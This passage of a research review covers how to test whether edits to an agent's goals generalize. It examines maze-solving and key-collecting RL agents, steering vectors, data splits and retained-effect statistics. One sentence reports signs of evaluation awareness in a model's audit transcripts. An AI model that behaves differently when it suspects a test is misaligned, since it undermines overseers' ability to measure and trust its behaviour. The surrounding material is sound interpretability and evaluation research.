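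In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used several of these shifts to test an unedited agent. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to move through grids described in text, one square at a time. The agent chose good moves less often when the grids were larger or had more walls. The researchers then changed the grids while keeping the difficulty constant, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. Each change preserves the grid's size, wall density and shortest route length. They compared each grid with its transformed version and found no statistically significant difference in any measure.

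They then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went toward the key. If an edited agent made the same detour, an observer might blame the edit for a habit that was already there. Researchers can rule out this error by giving the unedited system every test they give the edited one.

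Language models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of the audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Separate inputs for finding, tuning and testing

The safest design divides the inputs into three parts. Researchers build the edit with the first, choose its layer and strength with the second, and keep the third for the final test. The first two parts make up the discovery set. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) follows this design with SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled as positive or negative. The three parts contain 67,349, 872 and 1,821 sentences, and the paper tunes the steering strength only on the second.

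Many studies split their data into only two parts, so they tune on one of them. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a search over layers and steering strengths, scored on five of the questions used to produce the vectors. This is acceptable if the final test uses other questions, although five is few for choosing among many settings.

Tuning on the test questions is a more serious problem. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) trained a probe at every layer and steered at the layer whose probe scored best on the test questions. They acknowledge that this makes the reported probe scores optimistic. Choosing the layer this way also puts the test questions in the discovery set, even though the vectors came from other questions.

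Near-copies of test inputs can also leak into the tuning data. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), each question appears twice, with its two options in opposite orders. The study keeps both versions on the same side of the split, since otherwise a test question could appear in the tuning half with only its options swapped. Even so, only 85% to 88% of the test questions in each trial had played no part in tuning. In maze experiments, two runs in the same layout from different starting squares are also near-copies, so researchers need to split the inputs by layout to test whether an edit holds in new ones.

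The same rule applies to distant settings. A researcher who finds that an edit fails in larger mazes may raise the steering coefficient until the edit works there. The larger mazes are then part of the discovery set, and the success shows only that some edit works in them. To learn whether the original edit carried over, the researcher has to keep its layer and strength fixed.

### Levels where the old and new targets conflict

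A test level says little about an edit if an agent with the old objective would behave in the same way as one with the new objective. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a formal version of this point. They consider a true goal and a proxy that resembles it during training, but the definition also works for a new and an old target. Let π be a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and let V(π; θ) be the average reward that it earns in level θ. The level does not distinguish the targets if

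argmax_π V_old(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V_new(π; θ)

A level distinguishes the old target from the new one if at least one policy that is best for the old target is not best for the new one. This is a weak requirement, because the old target may have several best policies, and one of them may also be best for the new target. A stricter test would use only levels where none of the old target's best policies is best for the new one.

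In one of their environments, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that also contains a dish. A level can distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the dish" only if the two are apart, and most such levels do. The researchers tested their agents on 256 of these distinguishing levels. In another environment, where the cheese was usually in a corner, they kept the walls and starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions to map where the mouse reliably found it. A similar map for an edited agent could show whether it pursues the target everywhere or only near the positions used in the discovery set.

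Levels that distinguish the two goals also matter when researchers choose an edit. With ordinary random sampling of training levels, agents in two of the three environments kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, compared with the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun. An edit tuned on levels that rarely distinguish the goals could similarly leave the agent pursuing the wrong one.

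Even a level with a clear conflict can mislead if the two objects differ in an unintended way. When Langosco's group trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, its choice of the gem looked like a preference for colour over shape. But the game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this made the red line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time.

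Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler test. Every maze was 5 × 5, the objects stayed visible after shrinking, and touching either object ended the run. The mazes had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed that set each network's starting weights and training levels. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels.

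They also measured how often an agent touches the wrong object by accident. In mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs. They therefore treated 80% as a full preference for an object. Someone who expected 100% would have mistaken 80% for a partial preference.

Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem. This is probably because the network receives separate grids for red, green and blue light, and yellow consists of red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green grid would tend to go for a green line, while one that relied on the red grid would not. In agents trained on black backgrounds, the preference between green and red lines accounted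 for 56% of the variation in the preference between the gem and the red line. "Colour over shape" was therefore a poor description of what many of these agents pursued, and testing a single pair of objects could not have shown this. An edited objective likewise needs tests against several alternatives, each differing from the target in a different way.

### Losing the objective or losing the skill

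Ramanauskas and Şimşek recorded both where each run ended and how long it took, to distinguish a changed objective from a lack of skill. Trained agents needed 4 steps on average, and an agent moving at random needed 96. An agent that consistently reaches an unexpected object in about 4 steps is still competent but has a different objective. If it takes around 90 steps, its choice of object is weak evidence about its objective.

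Researchers can also count how many of the edited agent's runs end at the new target, the old target, or neither. If the agent goes efficiently to the old target, the edit has probably failed to change its objective in that setting. If it reaches neither, the level may be too hard or the edit may have damaged the agent's skill. Running the unedited agent in the same levels helps to separate these two explanations, because both versions will usually fail a level that is too hard.

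A perfect score may also be impossible. Some test levels in Abdel Sadek's study had no solution, so the score of agents trained only on distinguishing levels was a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, adjust for skill directly. They compare a model's score on a task with the score it could have reached by making full use of its measured abilities:

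goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score given its abilities − random score)

One of their tasks is to build the tallest tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of the blocks' heights. The researchers first recorded how accurately a model estimated the height of one block when that was its only task. They then simulated the tower task with errors of the same size, always choosing the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. Most of the models, which dated from 2025 or earlier, fell short of full goal-directedness across the tasks, often because they took too few measurements.

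A model scores 1 on this measure if it makes full use of its abilities, even when those abilities are poor. The adjustment relies on researchers listing the abilities that the task requires. If they overlook one that the model lacks, the model's low score will look like evidence of a weak objective.

### The retained effect in an invented example

In an invented example, researchers take an agent that has learned to reach a red ball and edit it to seek a blue box. They find and tune the edit in ten mazes. Every maze contains both objects, and a run ends when the agent touches either one. The researchers then stop changing the edit and run the agent with and without it in three settings: the original ten mazes from new starting squares, new mazes of the same size, and larger mazes.

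| Setting | Reaches the box before the edit | Reaches the box after the edit | Change in percentage points | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery mazes, new starting squares | 20% | 80% | 60 | (matched effect) |
| New layouts | 22% | 68% | 46 | 46 / 60 = 0.77 |
| Larger mazes | 20% | 45% | 25 | 25 / 60 = 0.42 |

The matched effect is the 60-point change on fresh runs in the discovery mazes. The retained effect is the change in another setting divided by the matched effect. The edit kept about three quarters of its strength in new layouts and about two fifths in larger mazes. Comparing only the rates after the edit would give 45 / 80 = 0.56 for the larger mazes. This overstates the retained effect because it attributes to the edit the 20% of runs in which the unedited agent touched the box anyway.

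The researchers next check whether the larger mazes were too hard. In these mazes, the unedited agent reached the ball in 75% of runs, the box in 20% and neither in 5%. The edited agent reached the box in 45%, the ball in 40% and neither in 15%. The increase in runs that reached neither suggests that the edit somewhat damaged the agent's navigation. But the edited agent reached the ball twice as often in these mazes as in the discovery mazes (40% of runs versus 20%), so it often seems to have kept its old objective.

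An adjustment similar to Everitt's supports this reading. If the generator places the two objects in the same way, the unedited agent's 75% success with the ball in the larger mazes can be taken as the best possible rate for the box. The edit could then have raised success with the box from 20% to 75%, a gain of 55 points. It added 25 points, or 0.45 of the possible gain. In the discovery mazes, the unedited agent reached the ball in 80% of runs, and the edit achieved the full possible gain of 60 points. Correcting for skill therefore raises the figure for larger mazes only from 0.42 to 0.45.

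The ratio becomes useless when the matched effect is near zero. Suppose another edit raises the target rate by 2 points in the discovery mazes and 6 points in new layouts. Its retained effect is 3, which looks very successful. But if chance had made the matched effect 1 point or −1 point instead, the ratio would be 6 or −6. At exactly zero, the ratio is undefined. Researchers should report the changes themselves next to the ratio, and leave out the ratio if they can't show that the edit worked in the matched setting.

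The survey of zero-shot generalization describes a related problem with the generalization gap, which is training performance minus test performance. A random policy is likely to have a gap of about zero because it does equally badly in both settings. Like the retained effect, the gap is hard to interpret without knowing how well the system did in the first setting.

### A grid of source and test settings

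The invented example has one source setting, the discovery mazes. A fuller design builds a separate edit in each setting and tests every edit in every setting. The results form a grid with a row for each source setting and a column for each test setting. The diagonal contains the matched effects, where each edit is tested in the setting it was built in.

Nguyen's study has two such grids, a four-by-four grid for different kinds of hint and a three-by-three grid for different question sets. Its steering vectors were meant to make a model mention, in its written reasoning, a hint planted in a question. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, which was always wrong. For the largest model, Gemma-3 12B, the matched effects with the professor hint were 26 points on the MMLU question set, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA.

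The effect of a vector moved to another question set depended far more on the test set than on the set where the vector was built. Across the three models, this effect had a correlation of 0.97 with the matched effect on the test set and only 0.22 with the matched effect on the set where the vector was built. Part of the 0.97 came from shared noise, because both effects were calculated from the same questions and unsteered answers. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions for the two effects, the correlation fell to 0.75, though some of that drop came from the smaller samples.

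This pattern makes the retained effect harder to interpret. A vector with a matched effect of 6 points on GPQA could easily have a retained effect above 1 on MMLU, just because the model is easier to steer there. Similarly, a low retained effect may mean that every edit has a weak effect in the test setting. The grid includes an edit built in the test setting, so we can compare the original edit with it. Suppose that an edit built in the larger mazes of the invented example raised the target rate there by only 30 points. The original edit's 25 points would then look much better than its retained effect of 0.42 suggests.

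The grids also contain matched effects near zero. Gemma-3 4B barely responded to steering on any of the question sets, so Nguyen and colleagues conclude that there was little effect to transfer, which is different from poor transfer. Qwen-3.5 9B showed almost no matched effect on MMLU or BBH, yet vectors built from those sets worked on GPQA. A retained effect would be meaningless for those vectors, even though they did carry over.

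An average change can also hide changes in both directions. With the professor hint on GPQA, steering made Gemma-3 12B mention the hint in 22% of cases where it previously hadn't, and stopped it from doing so in another 16%. The net gain was only 6 points, but the edit changed the result in 38% of cases. Comparing each question before and after the edit, and counting gains and losses separately, shows whether the edit mostly moves the system toward the target or mainly disturbs it. The researchers also checked locality and found that steering made incoherent or repetitive reasoning 2 to 3 points more common on average across the GPQA tests.

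### How much a small test can establish

Tests in distant settings often involve few runs, so a complete failure is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose an edited agent reaches its target in 0 of 18 runs. An agent with a true success rate of p would produce this result with probability (1 − p)¹⁸, which is about 3% when p is 18%. The usual exact 95% interval therefore extends from 0 to about 18%, and the edit might still work in more than one run in six.

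Ratios need larger samples because both the numerator and the denominator are uncertain. If each rate in the invented example came from 100 independent runs, the approximate 95% interval for the retained effect would be 0.5 to 1.0 in new layouts and 0.2 to 0.6 in larger mazes. The researchers could be fairly confident that the edit weakened in larger mazes, but they could not rule out that it kept its full strength in new layouts. Testing on the same levels before and after the edit usually narrows these intervals, because differences in difficulty between levels then affect both rates alike.

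Running more tests on one edited network reduces uncertainty about that network only. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, using the same procedure with different seeds. Just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If researchers had edited only that agent, they could not have learned how the edit would work in the other 511, even by testing it in thousands of mazes. They would have to repeat the edit in several separately trained networks.

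## A maze-solving agent redirected from cheese

Mini and colleagues studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco's group had trained, found where its network represents the cheese, and used that representation to send the mouse elsewhere. As far as they knew, nobody had previously located a representation of a goal inside a trained agent.

The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which compute each activation from a small patch of the previous layer. It receives a 64 × 64 pixel picture of the whole maze and chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to stay put. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with extra walls filling the picture around the smaller ones. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. No maze contains a loop, so exactly one direct route connects any two squares.

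In training, the cheese always lay within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues then placed it anywhere in the maze, and focused on mazes with a "decision square", a fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the top-right corner. In 5,239 runs of these mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the path distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The last is odd, because only the path determines how far the mouse has to walk. In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. In the maze generated from seed 0, for example, it tended to settle in a dead end well below the corner.

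The unedited mouse therefore pursued different things in different layouts. An edit that works by redirecting its pursuit of cheese could fail in layouts where the mouse would have ignored real cheese.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

The researchers looked through the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 whose high activations moved when they moved the cheese. In channel 55, for example, activations were positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere.

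To test whether these channels affect the mouse's behavior, they used a form of activation patching called resampling, copying the 11 channels' activations from a run in a second maze into a run in the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the copying shouldn't change the mouse's behavior when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if the walls differ. When the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as though it were there in the first.

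Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed, and in 11% when they matched. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about other things. The 40% is harder to judge because the action shouldn't be expected to change every time. Two cheese positions can lie in the same direction from a fork, and the mouse ignores some positions. For example, when the second maze had its cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually headed for the top right.

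A second resampling test gave weaker support. It measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes. Resampling the 11 cheese channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% with cheese in a random place and 0.88% with cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. As predicted, the cheese's position mattered only for the cheese channels. But even with cheese in the same place, resampling these channels had a larger effect than resampling the random ones, which is some evidence against the idea that they carry only the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues suspect that they had picked channels with large effects in general. They also point out that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few at important squares, and some squares, such as those halfway down a corridor, leave the mouse little to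 decide.

### Sending the mouse to a chosen square

The simplest edit raises a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position of the target square. Real cheese normally produces much lower values in that channel, around 0.6. The strength of the edit was chosen by hand in the seed-0 maze, so that maze is part of the discovery set.

The edited mouse often went to the chosen region and ignored the cheese. When the researchers set the same activations to +5.5 in other mazes of the same size, some mice went to the new target, while others kept to the route toward the top-right corner. In some mazes, the most likely route didn't change. This comparison is qualitative because it consists of pictures of routes in individual mazes.

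For a numerical comparison, Mini and colleagues defined the normalized path probability. Let s₀ be the starting square and sₜ the target, with the direct route between them taking t steps. At each square sᵢ on the route, the policy π gives some probability to the action aᵢ that continues along it. The measure is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

P_path(sₜ | π) = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁ | sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

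Taking the t-th root makes long and short routes comparable. If the mouse takes the right step with probability 0.8 at every square, the score is 0.8 whether the target is 3 steps away or 30.

The researchers removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every open square in turn, and averaged the scores. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels by setting one activation in each to +1.0.

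These scores measure single steps, so the chance of following a whole route is much lower. A mouse that takes the right step with probability 0.695 follows a ten-step route exactly with probability 0.695¹⁰, or about 2.6%. At 0.647 per step, the chance is about 1.3%, so a small difference in the score can double the chance of a perfect run.

But a perfect run is a stricter test than reaching the target. If the mouse in this example stayed put whenever it failed to step forward, it would still arrive eventually. The score can also be too high. Suppose the mouse takes nine steps down a corridor with probability 0.99 each, then takes the final turning with probability 0.05. Its score is about 0.73, which is above the average for the 11-channel edit, even though it nearly always turns away from the target at the end. Counting the runs that ended at the target would have measured the edit's reach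 more directly.

Mini and colleagues also placed real cheese on each target square, and the mouse was then more likely to take the direct route than after any of their edits. This comparison shows how well the network can guide the mouse to a square when the whole network registers cheese there. They conclude that other parts of the network also track cheese, and that their edits left these unchanged.

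The edits worked least well for targets far from the route between the start and the top-right corner. In a test over 100 mazes, the researchers edited seven of the 11 channels. The average score fell from roughly 0.9 for targets on that route to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. The unedited mouse is also unlikely to visit such distant squares, so they divided each score by the unedited network's score for the same square. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit still helped even where it rarely succeeded. One of the researchers guessed that in the largest mazes, an edit to about 11 activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but had not checked this.

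Scores also fell as mazes got larger, whether the edit changed one channel, seven or 11. Distance could explain some of this, since a larger maze has more squares far from the route to the corner. Comparing squares at equal distances in mazes of different sizes would separate the effect of distance from that of maze size.

The fall is also the opposite of what the researchers first thought. Several months before the paper, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, wrote in *Maze-solving agents* (2023) that the mouse tended to be harder to redirect in smaller mazes. That impression came from looking at individual mazes, as did most of the findings about whether steering vectors carry over between mazes.

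Even so, the single-activation edit generalizes to some extent. The researchers tuned its strength in one maze (seed 0), and it raised the chance of reaching the target in many others. We can't tell how much of its effect carried over, because they don't report an average score for the seed-0 maze alone to compare against.

### The cheese vector

The second kind of edit uses the cheese vector, which is the same layer's activations in a given maze with the cheese present minus its activations with the cheese absent. The researchers compute this vector with the mouse at the starting square, then add α times the vector to the layer's activations at every step in that maze.

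With α = −1, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. In 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, so the vector's effect was more specific than a general disturbance of the network.

However, each of the 100 mazes had its own cheese vector, so the large drop comes from testing each vector in the maze it was made for. This shows that the method for making the edit works in many mazes, but not whether a vector from one maze works in another.

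Adding the vector with α = +1 had almost no effect, although it should have made the mouse seek cheese more often if the vector controlled a general drive toward cheese. Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, suggested that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at one particular place. Subtracting it would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would change little because the network had already detected the cheese.

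There is a simple reason to expect this. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, because

(with cheese) − [(with cheese) − (without cheese)] = (without cheese)

The equation no longer holds exactly once the mouse has moved, but moving the mouse shouldn't greatly change the activations around distant cheese, because convolutional layers compute each activation mostly from the nearby part of the picture. A commenter on the project's blog post made a similar point by imagining the same subtraction on the picture's pixels, where it would just erase the cheese. The commenter expected the subtraction to work at any layer where the network is still mostly decoding the picture, but not once the network has begun to plan its moves.

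If Grietzer's suggestion is right, a vector should also work in other mazes where the cheese is in the same place, however different the walls are, and fail where the cheese is far away. Mini and colleagues found both. A vector from the seed-0 maze made the mouse ignore cheese in the seed-795 maze, which has different walls but has its cheese in the same position. In the seed-3 maze, the same vector did nothing. Vectors often carried over if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position in each direction. The researchers judged this limit qualitatively by looking at individual mazes, and they don't give a success rate for each distance. The limit does fit the coarseness of the layer, whose 16 × 16 grid covers a picture of 25 × 25 maze squares, so two squares are little more than one grid cell.

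The researchers tested whether the edit has the same effect as hiding the cheese by comparing the edited mouse with an unedited mouse in the same maze without cheese. The behaviour was essentially identical in two of the mazes they show but differed in a third, from seed 7. Hiding the cheese is therefore a good approximation to what the vector does, but not a complete description.

The cheese vector is therefore a clear case of a context-bound edit. It can carry over to a maze with new walls but fail in the same maze if someone moves the cheese across it.

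### The top-right vector

Another vector draws the mouse toward the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse went to the top right more often when the maze had an open path to the extreme corner. Turner added such a path to a copy of a maze and subtracted the original maze's activations from the copy's. Adding the resulting vector with α = 1 in the seed-0 maze made the mouse go all the way to the corner instead of stopping in the dead end below, as it had before.

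At the decision squares of 100 mazes, adding the top-right vector raised the probability of turning toward the corner. As with the cheese vector, the researchers computed a separate vector for each maze. Raising α did not steadily increase the effect, and at α = 20 the mouse became more likely to go down or left. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

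Turner also moved top-right vectors between mazes, and they transferred better than the cheese vector. The table lists each transfer described for both kinds. The results are all qualitative, because the researchers judged each transfer from a map of the mouse's preferred moves.

| Vector | Maze it came from | Maze it was used in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese, subtracted | Seed 0 | Seed 795, with cheese in the same position | The mouse ignored the cheese |
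| Cheese, subtracted | Seed 0 | Seed 3 | No effect |
| Top-right, added | Seed 0 | Seed 2 | The mouse went to the top-right corner |
| Top-right, added | Seed 0 | Seed 28 | The mouse went up and then right, but stopped short of the corner |
| Top-right, added | Seed 1 | Seed 60 | The mouse went to the middle of the maze |

Mini and colleagues say that the top-right vector "often transfers to other mazes". They suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner, and that adding the vector raises this priority. If so, this edit would be closer to changing a goal than the cheese-vector edit is.

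Two results fit poorly with the idea that the vector raises the priority of reaching the corner. Subtracting the vector should then lower that priority, but it didn't make the mouse any less likely to go to the corner. Also, the mouse in the seed-60 maze went to the middle. The seed-1 maze is only 3 × 3 and sits in the centre of the picture, surrounded by extra walls, so its top-right corner is close to the centre too. A vector that marked this position would pull a mouse in a large maze toward the middle.

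On this reading, the top-right vector marks a place in the picture, much as the cheese vector does. It may carry over more often because the corner is in the same place in every maze of a given size, while the cheese's position varies. The seed-0 and seed-2 mazes, where the transfer worked well, are both 13 × 13. Testing one vector in many mazes of several sizes would show whether this explanation is right.

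Turner also tested whether the method depends on this particular network. Langosco's group had trained 15 maze networks, each with cheese in a different-sized region at the top right. Turner made new cheese vectors for the others and found that subtracting them worked in every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the evidence was ambiguous for the network trained with cheese in the top-right 2 × 2 squares. The exception was the network trained with cheese always in the corner square, which never pursued cheese elsewhere. This is good evidence that the method works across networks. It doesn't show that any one vector works more widely, because each network received its own.

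### A belief about the cheese or a goal

One reader of the blog post asked why Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. Here, a belief means only a record of the cheese's position that the rest of the network uses. If the reader is right, raising an activation in this channel gives the mouse false information about where the cheese is without changing its goal.

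Grietzer replied that several of the channels encode the cheese's position, but editing them doesn't always have the same effect. Changing channel 88 has much the same effect as changing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. Grietzer therefore thinks of each channel as a gate to a slightly different computation, which makes the mouse pursue cheese under slightly different conditions.

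Turner replied that any motivation in a network must be made of simple mechanical parts, and that one of these parts might look like a mere record of the cheese's position when seen alone. Turner uses "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese's position, if there is any cheese. Under this definition, changing where the network registers the cheese would be one way to change the motivation.

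The reader agreed that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to know which false belief would lead it to, for example, put red balls in a blue basket. Turner agreed that retargeting the search was probably not practical for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks. Turner was more interested in learning how training shapes a network's motivations.

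The evidence mostly supports the reader's interpretation. Grietzer's observation shows that the channels feed different computations, but a record of the cheese's position could also feed different computations. Turner's definition is reasonable, but it counts a change of belief as a change of motivation, so it can't distinguish the two. By the behavioural definition of an objective, a mouse that heads for wherever its network registers cheese has the same objective before and after the edit. This would also explain why subtracting the cheese vector usually resembled hiding the cheese, why adding it did nothing, and why the edited mouse sometimes ignored its new target just as it sometimes ignored cheese.

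The single-activation edit is also tied to a fixed position. To send the mouse to a gem instead of cheese, a researcher would have to find the gem in each maze, raise the activation at that position, and change the edit if the gem moved. With an edit to the goal itself, the network would locate the gem, as it already does with cheese.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a later study of the same network, describes channels nearer the output, in the last convolutional layer, that seem to signal directions. When the activations in channel 121 add up to more than 30, the mouse nearly always goes up. If the cheese is in the top-right region, as in training, this usually leads to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often points toward the top-right corner instead, and the mouse still goes up in about 95% of the cases tested.

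The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 × 15 squares with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese rose from 40% to 52%. It found cheese it had previously missed in 15.7% of the mazes, and missed cheese it had previously found in 3.5%. The edit only removed a signal to go up. It did not strengthen the goal of reaching cheese, as the scores alone might suggest. The researcher chose these mazes because the mouse seldom needs to go up in them, and the same edit could well make it worse at finding cheese near the top.

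The mouse's choice between the cheese and the corner arises somewhere between the channels that register cheese and those that signal a direction, but neither study found a single place that determines it. The later study suggests that there may be no such place, and that many components each favor a direction, with the final layers adding up their contributions. An edit to the goal would have to change which of two visible objects the mouse goes for, and the change would have to last when both objects move. These mazes contain only cheese, so the experiments could not test that.

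## A key-collecting agent made to change its target

The maze agent pursued only one kind of object. A master's thesis project at the University of Cape Town extended the maze work to an agent that pursues several objects in turn. The researchers wanted to know whether this agent's network has particular channels for its targets, like the maze agent's cheese channels, and how it switches from one target to the next.

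The agent plays Heist, another Procgen game, in which it moves through a maze to steal a gem. Up to three coloured locks block the way, and each needs a key of the same colour. According to *EnvGen* (2024), the agent can open each lock only after opening the one before it, and it scores only for the gem. In a level with all three locks, it has to collect the blue, green and red keys in that order, and then the gem.

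The network is a smaller version of the maze agent's, with five convolutional layers instead of 15. The researchers trained it for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of generated levels, because it failed to learn the game from a fixed set of a few hundred levels. The trained agent averaged a reward of 9.99 out of 10.

They then built a maze with four arms and no locks, and put one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of runs. Even before any edit, it was fetching keys it didn't need, much as the agent from Langosco's group did.

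### The same channels for every target

To see how the network distinguishes its targets, the researchers put the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze and recorded the network's activations as the agent walked to an object at the end of one arm. At each step, they ran the network on four versions of the same picture, with the blue key, green key, red key or gem as the object. They averaged each channel's activations over the whole grid.

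The same channels responded to all four versions, but at different levels. If the network had a separate channel for each object, different channels should have responded to different versions. As the agent walked, the averages for the four objects rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in layer conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, which is closer to the output.

This doesn't show that the agent uses the activation level to choose a target. The objects differ in colour, so a layer that only detected colour could also activate at a different level for each one.

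A channel can also mix several signals that the network keeps separate in some other form. The researchers checked for this with sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. As with the channels, a single feature could redirect the agent to several objects, depending on its value. However, linear probes on conv3a identified the current target with 99.3% accuracy, so some combinations of channels do distinguish the targets clearly.

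The researchers suggest that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one. But the Heist network is also much shallower than the maze agent's, and the layer where they counted channels had only 32, compared with 128 in the maze agent's layer. A small network may share channels between targets because it has few of them. Training a full-sized network on Heist would help separate these explanations.

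### Adding one number to a whole layer

If the activation level marks the current target, then shifting the level should change the target. The researchers tried this by adding the same number, c, to every activation in a layer:

h ← h + c

This amounts to a steering vector whose entries are all 1, with c as the steering coefficient. Unlike the cheese vector, it doesn't come from comparing two inputs. The researchers tried many values of c in the four-armed maze and counted how often the agent collected each object.

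At conv4a, an offset of +4.8 made the agent collect the green key in 94% of runs. The unedited agent chose blue in 93% of runs and so chose green in at most 7%, which means the offset raised the green rate by at least 87 percentage points. Steering the agent to the red key was harder, with a best result of 52% at an offset of −5.8. The researchers attribute this to training, where red is always the last key, so the agent has the strongest habit against fetching it first.

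The results differed in other layers. At conv2a, which is nearer the input, an offset of only +0.30 sent the agent to the red key in 75% of runs, whereas another layer had needed a large negative offset. Raising the conv2a offset to +0.40 increased gem collection to 12.2%. Gem collection was highest at conv1a, the earliest layer, where it reached 50% with the best offset, compared with 3% at conv4a. The researchers think that an edit this early may bypass the learned order because it acts before the network has selected a target. They acknowledge that it is hard to predict which offset will lead to which object.

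The agent could still navigate and usually reached one of the objects, although it more often collected nothing at the largest offsets. Probes predicted the current target best from the middle convolutional layers. They predicted the direction of movement best from a later layer, fc2, though with only 67.3% accuracy. The network may therefore identify a target before it computes how to reach it, which could explain why an edit can change the target and leave navigation intact.

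The evidence from conv1a is harder to interpret. A probe on the whole layer identified the target in only 20.0% of cases, yet several single channels identified the blue or red key with over 90% accuracy. That probe should be able to use those channels, so its low score may come from how the researchers set it up.

The researchers also tried many other edits, including object-specific steering vectors like those in the maze study, and found them far less effective than the offset. As with the Craftax agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, researchers can't necessarily change the target using a direction that lets them read it.

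### Imitating a later stage of the game

The researchers found a possible explanation for the offset when they tracked the activations through whole games. In the channels that varied most, the average activation jumped each time the agent collected something. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 at the start of a game to −0.8 later.

In maps of this channel, activations are strongly negative along the parts of the maze the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object rise to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating.

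At the start of the game, a positive offset may therefore make the rest of the network compute as if the agent already had the blue key. In training, the agent collects the blue key first and the green key second, so the network would then send it to the green one. If this is right, the offset gives the network a false record of the agent's progress but does not change the order it learned. The maze edits raised a similar doubt.

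The explanation doesn't fit every result. Collecting a key changes the activations mainly in one region, whereas the offset raises them everywhere, so the edit copies the average level of a later stage but not its pattern. A negative offset should imitate an earlier stage, yet at conv4a it sent the agent to the red key. The researchers suggest some kind of "wraparound effect" but are unsure. The conv2a results fit better, because the effect for the red key was strongest at +0.30 and the effect for the gem rose sharply at +0.40, which matches their order in the game. The researchers also say they can't be certain that the offset works through the network's usual mechanism for choosing a target.

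### Setting regions to zero

If negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, then setting them to zero should keep it away from those places. The researchers tested this in the four-armed maze by clamping the activations in three regions to zero. They didn't change the walls, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In every run, it went to an unclamped region. In one illustration, it turned away from the blue key and took the green key instead.

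This is stronger evidence about the network's own mechanism than the offset results are, because zero is within the normal range of these activations.

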